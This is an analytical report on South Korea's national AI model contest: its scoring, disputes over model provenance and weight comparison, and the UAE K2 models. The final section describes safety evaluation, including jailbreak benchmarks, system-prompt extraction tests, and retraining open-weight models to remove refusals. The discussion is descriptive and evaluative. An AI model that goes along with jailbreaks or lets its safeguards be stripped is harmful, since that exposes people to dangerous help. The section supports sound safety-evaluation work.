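Both rounds so far have given 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to an expert panel and 25 to users. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* describes how the first round worked in January 2026. The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, ran tests worth 10 of the benchmark points. Thirteen widely used international tests were worth another 20, and tests tied to specific targets were worth the remaining 10. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 experienced AI users, including startup founders, tried websites that the teams had built on their models.

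LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. It scored 33.6 on benchmarks, 31.6 with the experts and a perfect 25 with the users. The perfect user score is surprising, since on an ordinary rating scale all 49 users would have had to give LG the top mark. The ministry may have scaled the ratings so that the best team received full marks. If so, this round's user scores aren't comparable with those from the next round, where full marks required top ratings from everyone.

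NC AI and Naver Cloud were eliminated, Naver Cloud because the ministry ruled that its model did not meet the originality requirement. This left three teams instead of the planned four, so the ministry opened a replacement place. Motif won it in February (Asia Business Daily, *Government*, 2026) and had about six months to catch up.

### Round two: four teams within five points

For the second round, the ministry replaced the international tests with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine difficult tests. The index was worth 25 points and the NIA's tests 15.

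The expert panel had three members from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes. They spent about five days reading the teams' submissions and questioning them. Strategy and technology counted for 10 points, achievements and plans for another 10, and wider impact for 15, up from 10 in the first round. To limit the influence of any one judge, the ministry dropped the highest and lowest of the ten marks and averaged the other eight:

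$$\text{expert score} = \frac{1}{8}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i - s_{\max} - s_{\min}\right)$$

This protects a team from one hostile judge, but not from an opinion that several judges share.

Two panels scored the user part. Forty-nine heads of AI startups accounted for 15 points, and a new panel of 185 members of the public accounted for 10. For the public panel, the ministry drew 200 people at random from about 1,400 applicants, within quotas for age and sex. It then lost some to conflicts of interest and others because they never submitted ratings. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said officials also screened for block votes, such as ballots giving one company full marks or the minimum.

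Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the full results.

| Part (maximum) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA tests (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Startup heads (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
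| Public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| **Total (100)** | **70.6** | **69.9** | **69.0** | **65.8** |

Motif led the benchmarks with 24.6 points in total but came last with the experts and with both user panels, where it scored 14.1 points.

### What decided the result

The ministry converted each point on the 0-to-100 index into a quarter of a contest point. Motif scored 47.4 on the index, which gives 11.9 contest points. (Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, use the rounded figure of 47 and get 11.75.) LG scored 31.0, so Motif's lead of about 16 index points became a lead of about four contest points.

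According to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026), the best score worldwide at the time was 63, for a Claude Opus model from the American company Anthropic. That score would have earned under 16 of the 25 points, so the index had less influence than its nominal weight suggests.

Anyone can use the published marks to recalculate the contest under other rules. The next table shows the results without one or both user panels, then with both panels and only the index conversion changed.

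| Rule | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As applied | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
| Without the public panel | 63.1 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 60.1 | Motif |
| Without the startup heads | 59.0 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 57.4 | Motif |
| Without either user panel | 51.5 | 51.8 | 50.1 | 51.7 | LG |
| Full index marks for matching the world's best model (63) | 75.7 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 | Motif |
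| Full index marks for matching the best contestant (47.4) | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | LG |

Ryu told reporters on 18 August that the public panel had not affected who was eliminated, and the recalculation supports him. His claim that it was hard to call any one part of the assessment decisive is harder to defend, because LG would have finished last without the 25 user points.

Motif's argument about the conversion is only partly right. Measuring the teams against the world's best model would have widened the gaps, but Motif would still have lost, because it needed each index point to be worth about 0.45 contest points instead of 0.25. The project's goal was to reach 95 percent of the performance of the leading models, which Money Today puts at about 57 index points. If the ministry had given full marks for reaching that goal, LG and Motif would have finished about 0.1 points apart, too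 close to tell from rounded figures which was ahead.

The ministry's formula is still defensible, because a proportional scale is the simplest choice and it's better to fix a formula before the results are known than afterwards. But in choosing the scale, the ministry also decided how much technical performance should matter.

### Motif's objection

*모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) reports that Motif at first accepted its elimination, then changed its mind nine days later. On 27 August it filed a formal objection asking for each team's scores, the reasoning behind the index conversion, the experts' criteria and an explanation of whether the users had known which company made each model. According to 세계일보's *글로벌 벤치마크 1위하고 탈락한 모티프, 독파모 평가 이의제기*, Motif also asked why the experts had ranked LG first when LG had more than doubled the size of its model for a small gain in benchmark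 scores. Motif asked for a reassessment but said it would not return for the third round whatever the outcome.

The ministry replied that the contest is meant to produce models people will use. Kim Kyung-man, its head of AI policy, said that the extra weight on usefulness served the project's purpose, and that the teams had agreed to it and the ministry had announced it in advance (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). This is a fair defence of the weights, since a government that wants a model for factories and public offices has good reason to ask whether people can work with it. It is a weaker defence of the conversion, which Motif challenged separately. Han and Kim also questioned whether the ministry had explained the formula clearly enough to the teams.

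The detailed scores came out in three steps. On 18 August the ministry announced who had advanced and gave only the average for each of the three main parts and the gap between first and fourth place. Two days later it named the top scorer in each of the five components. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) describes this as the same level of detail as in round one. The ministry said it was holding back the rest to avoid harming the companies. On 27 August, after Motif's statement, the other teams agreed to disclosure and the ministry released everything the same day.

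The worry about harm had some basis. 조 and 민 (2026) report in *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다…탈락 기업의 낙인효과만 남을까* that eliminated companies suffered stigma and falling share prices even though their technology was strong. But by 27 August Motif's loss was already public, and the press had obtained its component scores on the day of the announcement. Withholding the other teams' marks mainly prevented people from checking the result.

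NIPA, the state agency that administers the contest, told Motif on 10 September that its objection had been dismissed, and the ministry said it would explain the reasons separately (김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). Kim Kyung-man had said that the review would focus on unfairness in procedure and form, so the dismissal doesn't settle whether the formula was good.

### Was the benchmark lead real?

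Motif's rivals complained in turn that Motif kept attacking the assessment without answering suspicions about its model. The background is a dispute over "benchmaxing", or tuning a model to particular tests. In July, AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, approached teams in the contest and offered data and methods for raising specific benchmark scores, according to industry sources in 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. The article doesn't name any team that accepted.

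The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the allegation out of the scoring. This finding is only slightly reassuring, because Artificial Analysis tests a model by sending it questions and reading the answers, and can't see the developer's training data. A model trained heavily on tasks similar to those in the test could pass such a check.

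The NIA's tests are only a weak check on the index. Motif led LG by 16 points on the index but came last on the NIA's tests, 0.1 points behind LG. The index leans towards agents, coding and hard reasoning, while the NIA's tests include Korean language, general knowledge and instruction following. Motif's strengths may have been narrower than the index suggested, but the same pattern would appear if Motif were simply much better at agent tasks.

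### What user panels can measure

User panels can catch failures that benchmarks miss, such as awkward Korean or answers that are correct but unhelpful. However, factors unrelated to the model can also influence panellists. In August, for example, they knew which company had made each model.

Both panels rated the models from 1 to 5, and the published totals can be turned back into averages.

| Panel | SK Telecom | LG | Upstage | Motif |
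|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup heads (49) | 3.86 | 3.76 | 3.59 | 2.80 |
| Public (185) | 3.77 | 3.79 | 3.65 | 2.85 |

Motif trails LG by almost one point in both panels. If individual ratings vary by about one point around the average, the margin of error is roughly 0.14 for the startup heads and 0.07 for the public, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Chance could easily explain the order of the other three, as LG came first in the public vote by only three rating points out of a possible 925.

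Motif suspects that brand recognition affected the ratings, since LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG overall and 4.8 behind it in the user part. Brand recognition would therefore have to account for more than two-thirds of the user gap to change who was eliminated, which seems a lot. Upstage is also a startup, and it scored close to the two conglomerates. The heads of AI startups, who presumably know the industry well, marked Motif down about as much as the public did. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Upstage had been in the contest since the start and was better known than Motif. Nobody has established how much recognition affected the ratings, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*.

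The websites may matter more than the names, because each team supplied its own, so panellists were rating the interface, search tools and server speed along with the model. A small research company could easily lose a point on these. Park Seung-hee, an executive at Nara Knowledge Information, raised this problem in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, and proposed recording which model version and system the panel used so that others could check the results later.

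The ministry and the three remaining teams are now discussing anonymous testing for the third round. Officials doubted that it would work, because a panellist can often identify a model by questioning it. Some teams replied that imperfect anonymity is still better than showing the company's name on the screen, which seems right. As of 3 November the ministry had not decided, although an industry source told 김 that the talks were moving towards hiding both company and model names. Anonymity would not fix the website problem. The ministry would still need to either put every model behind the same interface or openly accept that it is scoring products.

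### Did safety count?

Safety counted for very little. It appears by name only in the NIA's 15 points, where Kim lists "safety" and "social safety" among eight areas, while 서 lists seven areas and includes safety only once. If the areas had equal weight, safety would be worth 3.75 points out of 100 on Kim's list and about 2.1 on 서's.

Safety carried so little weight that SK Telecom or Upstage could have scored zero on both safety areas and still finished ahead of Motif, though nothing suggests that either did badly on them. OhmyNews reported that the experts gave LG credit for managing its model's risks, but their three headings were strategy, achievements and impact, so risk management had no marks of its own. The experts also checked whether each model met a minimum standard of originality. The published criteria set no similar minimum for safety, so a team could make up for poor safety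 results with points from other areas, such as the quality of its website.

### Can outsiders repeat the scoring?

The arithmetic for some parts of the score is easy to check. Dividing each team's total user rating by the maximum possible and multiplying by 15 or 10 reproduces all eight published user scores, and the index conversion also checks out. Anyone with enough hardware could also rerun the benchmark tests whose questions are public, because the teams released their weights.

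The NIA scores are harder to reconcile. In Kim's account, Upstage had the highest raw score, 732.4, and SK Telecom had 728.7, but SK Telecom led by 13.4 to 13.3 after conversion to the 15-point scale. A single conversion factor would have kept Upstage ahead, so either the ministry weighted the eight areas differently or one of the figures is wrong. Outsiders can't tell which without the weights.

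The expert part, worth 35 points, is the hardest to repeat. The ministry has published the headings and each team's mark, but Motif was still asking for the reasons behind them. The choice of judges has also become a political issue. Data submitted to parliament in October showed that five of the eight judges who chose the replacement team, Motif, had served on earlier panels in the contest, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*. Across all of NIPA's programmes, the busiest tenth of active judges handled 38 percent of assessments over five years, while 57 percent of those registered never took part. Experienced judges may be more consistent, but relying on a small group can mean that the same preferences persist from one round to the next.

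Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested replacing impressions of usability with measurements such as response delay, running cost, how well a model works with other software, and results from industry trials. Outsiders could repeat most of these measurements. He also proposed limiting foreign indexes to a pass mark or a weight of 20 to 30 percent, so that Korea does not spend its budget climbing a foreign leaderboard. The second round gave these indexes 25 points, which was already within that range.

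### The third round and the redesign

The three remaining teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry expects to choose two of them in mid-February. Only 1.6 points separated the teams in August, so modest changes to the rules could decide which two are chosen. The rules are still being negotiated, and the teams are taking part. One team has argued that benchmarks should count for less because developers can raise even a smaller model's score by concentrating on a particular test. That may be true, but all three teams scored below Motif on the index, which gives them an interest in making this argument.

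At least one team has responded to its weak marks by training for the benchmarks. LG came last on the benchmarks in August, and in November it opened free access to K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its contest model. By LG's own figures, its combined result on 24 measures rose by more than 70 percent in eight weeks, and its score on one test of office automation rose from 16.9 to 74.6. *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* (이, 2026) connects this emphasis on benchmarks with the August result. The new version supports two languages, down from ten, and LG published no Korean benchmark scores for it.

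The government has decided that the contest alone won't produce the model it wants. At a briefing on 2 October, Ryu said the contest would continue, with an emphasis on spreading Korean models through industry, while a separate project would try to build a frontier model. The draft 2027 budget gives the new project 4.7 trillion won, about 39 times the computing support for all three teams in the current round. About 3.9 trillion won of that would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors, according to 조 (2026), in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진*. Ryu considers it unrealistic to match the richest American companies and is aiming for roughly the level of China's best models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*).

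The reward for the contest's two winners is less clear. 세계일보's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* reports that officials first said support after February might change, then said the promised processors would still arrive. The winners may receive some preference in the frontier project, but Ryu wants other companies to have a fair chance too. The government plans to take a stake in whoever builds the frontier model, so the state-owned Korea Development Bank will also review applicants' finances. By early October the ministry had not settled the criteria for choosing among the applicants.

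## How can outsiders tell what a national model was built from?

Anyone who can download two models can check whether one contains the other's trained weights. In January 2026, such checks largely settled two disputes in South Korea's contest. They discredited a rival's accusation that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, and they showed that Naver Cloud had built on a vision component from Alibaba. Comparing weights is much less useful for detecting other kinds of dependence. A company can copy a published design, or train on text generated by a foreign model, and its weights will still look independent.

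### Why origin matters

The South Korean government was paying for a model of its own in case American or Chinese companies suddenly raised their prices or revoked their licences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. It therefore asked for models that Korean teams had designed and pretrained themselves, with no licensing problems involving other companies' models. A fine-tuned foreign model might score just as well without providing that protection.

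National projects that start from an existing model generally release their own under the base model's licence, as *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* notes, so any limits on use carry over. Korean critics feared that Alibaba might change Qwen's terms, but that fear is probably overstated for weights already released, since a standard licence such as Apache 2.0 is irrevocable.

A model built on another developer's model inherits any gaps in that model's documentation. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* entry lists Mistral-7B as the base of a model that Upstage released in 2023, and notes that Mistral has disclosed nothing about its training data. Upstage therefore could not have documented that data itself.

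A base model's errors or political slant might also survive fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can leave the weights almost unchanged. The American company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-3 by fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air, from China's Zhipu AI. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, by the Korean startup Sionic AI, compared the two models' normalisation weights, a small set of numbers that rescale the signals inside each layer. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90 percent of them in the first three layers but less than 10 percent from the fourteenth layer on. Even in the first layer, the average change was only about 0.0005.

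This measurement of weights makes inherited behaviour plausible, but it doesn't show whether the derived model inherited bias or mistakes. To measure inherited political bias, a researcher would need to ask the base model, the derived model and an unrelated model the same political questions. Without the unrelated model, the researcher couldn't separate inheritance from the effect of training on similar web text.

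### The accusation against Upstage

On 1 January 2026, Sionic AI's chief executive, Ko Suk-hyun, claimed in a published analysis that Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air. The ministry was due to announce its first elimination two weeks later. Ko's main evidence was the cosine similarity of the two models' normalisation weights, which KoreaTechDesk reports as 96.8 percent.

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures the angle between them:

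$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way. But normalisation weights usually start at 1 and stay positive during training, so the arrows for any two models point in roughly the same direction.

Suppose two lists have nothing to do with each other, but each has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The products $a_i b_i$ average 1, because the deviations from the mean cancel out. The squares average $1^2 + 0.2^2 = 1.04$ in each list. The cosine similarity is therefore about

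$$\frac{1}{1.04} \approx 0.96$$

Two unrelated lists score as 96 percent similar, almost the same as the figure in the accusation. Pearson correlation avoids this by subtracting each list's mean before comparing them, so it measures whether the same entries are unusually high or low in both. For these two lists, their correlation would be close to zero.

Sionic AI later made this correction itself. The table gives its results, along with figures for Naver's vision encoder from a separate analysis. Sionic AI used Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE as an unrelated comparison.

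| Pair | Weights compared | Cosine similarity | Correlation | Known relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air | Normalisation | 0.95 | 0.01 | In dispute |
| Solar Open 100B and Phi-3.5-MoE | Normalisation | 0.99 | 0.02 | None |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Normalisation | 1.00 | 1.00 | Fine-tuned from GLM |
| Naver's encoder and Qwen's | Vision encoder | 0.995 | 0.99 | Naver acknowledged using it |

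Solar Open looks about as close to a Microsoft model as to GLM, a Chinese model, if cosine similarity is the only measure. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied GLM's weights, matching layers should have been clearly more similar than other pairs, but their average similarity was 0.950, against 0.940 for the other pairs.

Normalisation weights can also fail to reveal copying. A copier could rescale them and compensate in the next set of weights, which would hide the match without changing the model's answers. They are also a tiny part of the model, about 0.0004 percent according to Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon. Ko's analysis had not compared the rest, so it doesn't support Kim's claim, reported by Digital Today, that the remaining 99.9996 percent was completely different from other models. Sionic AI concluded more cautiously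 that these weights can't settle the question alone and that fuller methods should be applied to all the contest models.

### What Upstage's training records added

On 2 January, Upstage invited about 70 people from industry and government to its office and showed them training logs and checkpoints, while about 2,000 others watched online. Kim said the company had started from random weights and trained for three months. The loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, began high and fell gradually.

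The start of a loss curve is useful evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch. A model with random weights gives every token roughly the same probability, so its loss should begin near the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. For Solar Open, which has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, that is about 12.2. A model that began with trained weights would normally start with a much lower loss.

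A dishonest developer could invent a training log. Checkpoints are harder to fake, because outsiders who have the files can run them, check whether their loss matches the log, and compare the early weights with those of the suspected parent model. People who are only shown a loss curve at a briefing have to take the developer's word that it belongs to the model.

Outsiders can also check whether the claimed training run was possible. In the *Solar Open Technical Report*, Upstage says it used 480 of Nvidia's B200 processors and eventually reached 7,200 tokens per second on each. At that speed, training on 19.7 trillion tokens would take about 66 days, which fits the three-month schedule. At the initial 4,000 tokens per second, it would have taken about 119 days. This shows that Upstage had enough computing power, but not that it used that power as described.

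Kim's other numerical argument concerned the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Solar Open's vocabulary shares about 80,000 entries with GLM's, which has roughly 150,000. Kim put the overlap at 41 percent, compared with more than 70 percent for tokenizers of the same family. His figure is a share of Solar Open's vocabulary. The same entries make up 53 percent of GLM's smaller vocabulary, which is still below his threshold but closer to it.

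The dispute ended within days. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that Ko apologised, saying he had raised the suspicion without verifying it and that normalisation values alone could not support his conclusion. Upstage corrected the licence notice on some open-source code it had used to run the model. The corrected analysis is better evidence for Upstage than the briefing or the apology, because anyone can repeat it with the published weights.

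The ministry let Upstage through to the next round. At its 15 January briefing, translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), officials said experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited their references. The experts considered this an ethical shortcoming, not grounds for failing a team. *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* describes earlier claims that SK Telecom used code linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek to run its model.

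### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder

A few days after Upstage's briefing, developers circulated a comparison of the vision encoders in Naver Cloud's contest model and Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into numbers that the language model can process. The cosine similarity was 99.51 percent and the correlation at least 98.98 percent. Because the correlation is also high here, a shared average can't explain the match.

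Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and said that the "brain" was entirely its own and that it could switch to its own vision technology later. Industry sources cited in The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* said the encoder made up about 12 percent of the parameters, while Naver told the ministry that the proportion was low. Anyone with the weights can easily check the proportion by counting the parameters.

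The ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January even though the company's total score was among the top four, according to AJP's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (2026). Officials said Naver's own technical report stated that the company had used an open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. They described the weights as "frozen", meaning that Naver had not updated them in training.

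Naver gives a different account in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026). The company writes that the model uses the encoder architecture of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and that the encoder stayed "unfrozen" throughout training so that it could learn Korean landmarks and dense Korean text. The similarity figures fit this account better. A frozen copy would match its source exactly, apart from rounding, so a correlation of about 99 percent suggests that Naver started from Alibaba's weights and trained them a little further.

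The ministry may have been describing a different Naver model, because it mentioned audio encoders but the 32B report presents a model for text and vision. Naver's smaller *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) accepts audio.

The distinction probably didn't change the result. Vice Minister Ryu said Naver should have reset the weights completely and rebuilt them with its own data (The Korea Times), and fine-tuning an encoder falls short of that. But the distinction matters for later rounds, because developers could easily get around a ban on frozen foreign weights with a short period of extra training, which wouldn't satisfy a requirement to start from random weights.

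Naver accepted the decision and did not try to rejoin. *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (June 2026) presented Naver's own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, and a small model built on it. This supports Naver's claim that it could make the component itself, but does not show that it could have done so in time for the contest.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
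|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Reuse of another model's trained weights, often even after fine-tuning | Training on another model's answers |
| Architecture | A borrowed design | Whether the developer also took the weights |
| Tokenizer | A borrowed vocabulary | Who trained the model that uses it |
| Training logs | A start from random weights, if the log is genuine | That the log is genuine |
| Intermediate checkpoints | That the log describes real stages of the model's training | Who wrote the training data |

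A model's architecture is weak evidence of what it was built from, because developers openly borrow designs. Upstage writes that it kept the arrangement of specialised blocks, or experts, in Solar Open close to those in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5. Solar Open selects 8 of 128 experts for each token and adds one that all tokens share. Unlike GLM, it uses experts in every layer. This design is consistent with Upstage's account, but the model would also have a similar layout if Upstage had copied weights.

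Comparing weights across the whole model is much more informative. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tests seven methods on small language models of known ancestry. Three of the methods, including ordinary cosine similarity, perfectly separated related from unrelated models across 45 pairs. This is consistent with the lesson from Solar Open, because most weights in a language model are scattered around zero, so no shared average inflates the result.

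The remaining methods were less reliable. One compared singular values, which summarise how strongly a block of weights stretches its input in different directions. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses a measure based on singular values to separate models of independent origin from models in the same series, so the details of the method seem to matter. Another reason for caution is that the test models had about 30 million parameters, and Solar Open has more than 3,000 times as many.

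The same experiment included three "distilled" models, which learn by imitating another model's outputs, in its unrelated pairs. The three successful methods ranked them with the unrelated models, because imitation passes on behaviour without copying weights. A developer could therefore train heavily on a foreign model's answers without these methods detecting it.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test that gives the probability of seeing weights this similar if two developers had trained their models independently. A low probability is evidence that the models are related, but it doesn't show who copied whom, or whether one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other or both share a common ancestor. Answering those questions requires release dates and training records.

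Investigators who can't obtain the weights have to rely on weaker evidence. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that models rank as most likely. A randomly chosen pair of related models looked more similar than an unrelated pair about 86 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to choose which models to examine further, but not to disqualify a team from a contest.

### What should "from scratch" mean?

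The ministry had not settled this before the teams built their models. In early January, an official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria and that no global standard existed. By 15 January, the ministry was calling newly initialised weights a minimum condition. On 27 January, a senior official said teams could use open models if they showed they could develop models themselves, for example with loss logs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Independent K-Architecture Is Not Easy*. Ryu also promised that scores would vary with how much of the training a team had done itself.

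Requiring **own weights** is practical because outsiders can test for them using only the released model. It also rules out the cheapest shortcut, fine-tuning a strong foreign model and presenting it as a national one.

Some developers wanted a stricter rule requiring each team to design its own architecture. An anonymous industry representative told The Asia Business Daily that all five first-round teams had started from Chinese designs. Motif earned high marks for developing its architecture and tokenizer itself (Money Today, 2026). But a foreign supplier can't take back a published design, so this rule would do little to reduce the risk of losing access. It makes more sense if the government also wants Korean researchers to learn to design architectures.

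In Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argues for putting less weight on training from scratch and more on the right to modify and run the model independently. Naver might well have passed a test based on that right. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University counters that the contest's models are meant for core national infrastructure and must not carry a risk of technological dependence.

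Their disagreement is partly about how far ahead to look. A team with full rights to a foreign component can keep using it for years. But if the supplier stops publishing new versions, the team will need to know how to build a replacement, which it won't have learned from using the old one.

Requiring developers to use their **own data** would be the hardest standard to meet, especially if it excluded synthetic text from foreign models. Upstage's 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens make up about 23 percent of Solar Open's pretraining data and 64 percent of the data in the last phase before specialisation. Upstage generated them with its own Solar Pro 2 and other open models. To estimate the difficulty of its training questions, it also trained a classifier on answers from several models, including GLM-4.5-Air, which it had denied copying, and Alibaba's Qwen3.

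Using a model's answers to sort questions doesn't transfer its weights, so this is not evidence that Ko was right. But it does show how much foreign influence a model can have and still pass every weight test. Outsiders know about this use only because Upstage reported it. Naver similarly adapted OpenAI's tokenizer for Korean and fine-tuned a small Qwen model to filter its Korean text.

The ministry's technical criteria mentioned self-developed data. Applying that criterion strictly would probably have disqualified Upstage too, and enforcing it would have required access to every team's data pipeline. Synthetic text, like any downloaded dataset, poses little supply risk, but errors and bias in the foreign model's writing can enter the new model unnoticed.

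### The UAE's move to its own base

IFM, the Emirati institute, changed its approach although no contest required it to. Its first K2 Think, built on Alibaba's Qwen, would have failed the Korean ministry's test. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* nevertheless calls that model a flagship sovereign project and notes that it appeared only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, the country's large data-centre project.

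K2 Think V2 is built on IFM's own K2-V2. IFM released that model's logs and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can make the checks that people watching Upstage's briefing could not. They can run an early checkpoint, compare its loss with the log, and trace how the weights changed from that checkpoint to the finished model.

The change also lets outsiders examine what went into the base model, K2-V2, which they cannot do with Qwen2.5. K2 Think V2 still doesn't meet the strictest definition of "from scratch", because its training data includes Nvidia science questions. Those questions would not count against it under the rule that eliminated Naver, because that rule concerns weights.

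## What safety results do these projects publish?

These projects mostly publish refusal scores, which show how often a model, used as released, declines harmful requests. IFM gives the most detail, including some very poor results for K2 Horizon as an agent. In South Korea, LG AI Research highlights two tests that deal partly with Korean concerns. SK Telecom explains how it trained its latest model for safety but does not include safety among its evaluation categories.

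Refusal scores help an organisation decide whether to put a model on its website, but they help much less in deciding whether to publish the weights, because anyone who downloads the weights can change how the model behaves.

### Three kinds of test

In a refusal benchmark, the developer sends the model a list of harmful requests, and a judge (usually another language model) decides whether each answer is safe. Some requests are direct, while others use jailbreaks, which disguise the request or try to persuade the model to break its rules. The score measures how safely the model responds to these requests when it is used unmodified.

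A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the model can do a harmful task at all, such as breaking into a computer system. The evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, because a capable model that refuses scores zero, just like a model that can't do the task. The publisher can use the result to judge how much harm a release could enable at worst. That worst case matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because the developer of a hosted model can still restrict it later.

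Evaluators can also retrain the model to stop refusing and then test it again. This shows how much work it would take to remove the refusals.

A simple formula connects the three. If a model refuses a harmful task with probability $r$, and succeeds with probability $c$ when it tries, the chance that it does the harmful task is

$$(1-r)\,c$$

Refusal benchmarks estimate how often a model refuses harmful requests ($r$), and dangerous-capability evaluations estimate how much it could help with them if it complied ($c$). Retraining tests measure how easily an attacker can push $r$ towards zero, at which point only $c$ matters. A model with a 99 percent refusal rate could therefore be either harmless or very dangerous once someone has modified it.

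### K2 Think: a good average with bad parts

IFM's first K2 Think has an overall safety score of 0.75, where 1 is best. Cheng and colleagues ran 23 public tests with 100 cases each, grouped the tests into four areas, and averaged the four area scores.

| Area | Score | Weakest test in the area | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing high-risk content | 0.83 | PhysicalSafety | 0.49 |
| Staying safe over a conversation | 0.89 | DICES350 | 0.73 |
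| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | Resisting extraction of the system prompt | 0.35 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.72 | LatentJailbreak | 0.37 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | | |

The model did very well on several tests of blunt requests, scoring 0.99 on HarmfulQ and 0.97 on ToxiGen. It did badly on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, scoring 0.56. It scored 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks, giving unsafe answers more often than safe ones.

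The cyberattack result barely affects K2 Think's overall score, which is an average. The cyberattack test is one of three in its area, and that area is one of four, so the test carries a twelfth of the weight. If K2 Think had helped with every cyberattack request, its overall score would still have been 0.71.

With only 100 cases, the individual scores are also imprecise. The standard error of a score $p$ from $n$ independent cases is

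$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For HarmBench, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44/100}$, or about 0.05. The 95 percent range extends about twice that in each direction, so a larger sample of similar requests could plausibly have given anything from 0.46 to 0.66. The range for cyberattack help is 0.37 to 0.57. The overall score averages 23 tests, so its range is much narrower, at roughly 0.73 to 0.77, but it is the least informative number in the set. These ranges account only for chance in which cases were sampled, and any mistakes by the judge would add to the uncertainty.

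Cheng and colleagues discuss the weak results openly and say they are working on them, but the improvements they promise are for the "publicly deployed reasoning system", meaning the version IFM hosts. IFM had also released the weights, and a filter added to its website would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

They also give no safety scores for other models. Without a score for the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, readers can't tell whether IFM's training made the model safer or less safe.

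### K2 Think V2: what does "Critical" mean?

The results for K2 Think V2 look far better. MBZUAI reports 98.2 percent for content and public safety, 98.0 percent for truthfulness and reliability, and 97.3 percent for societal alignment, which covers bias and toxicity. The fourth area, data and infrastructure, covers privacy, personal information and physical safety. It scores 83 percent, and MBZUAI rates its risk level as "Critical".

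MBZUAI published the weights with the table, although a developer that calls a risk critical would normally be expected to fix it before release or explain why release is acceptable anyway. The announcement links to a full safety report, but neither the announcement nor the model card defines the risk levels or gives a score that a model must reach before release. According to the card, users are "solely responsible" for how they use the model and for the consequences.

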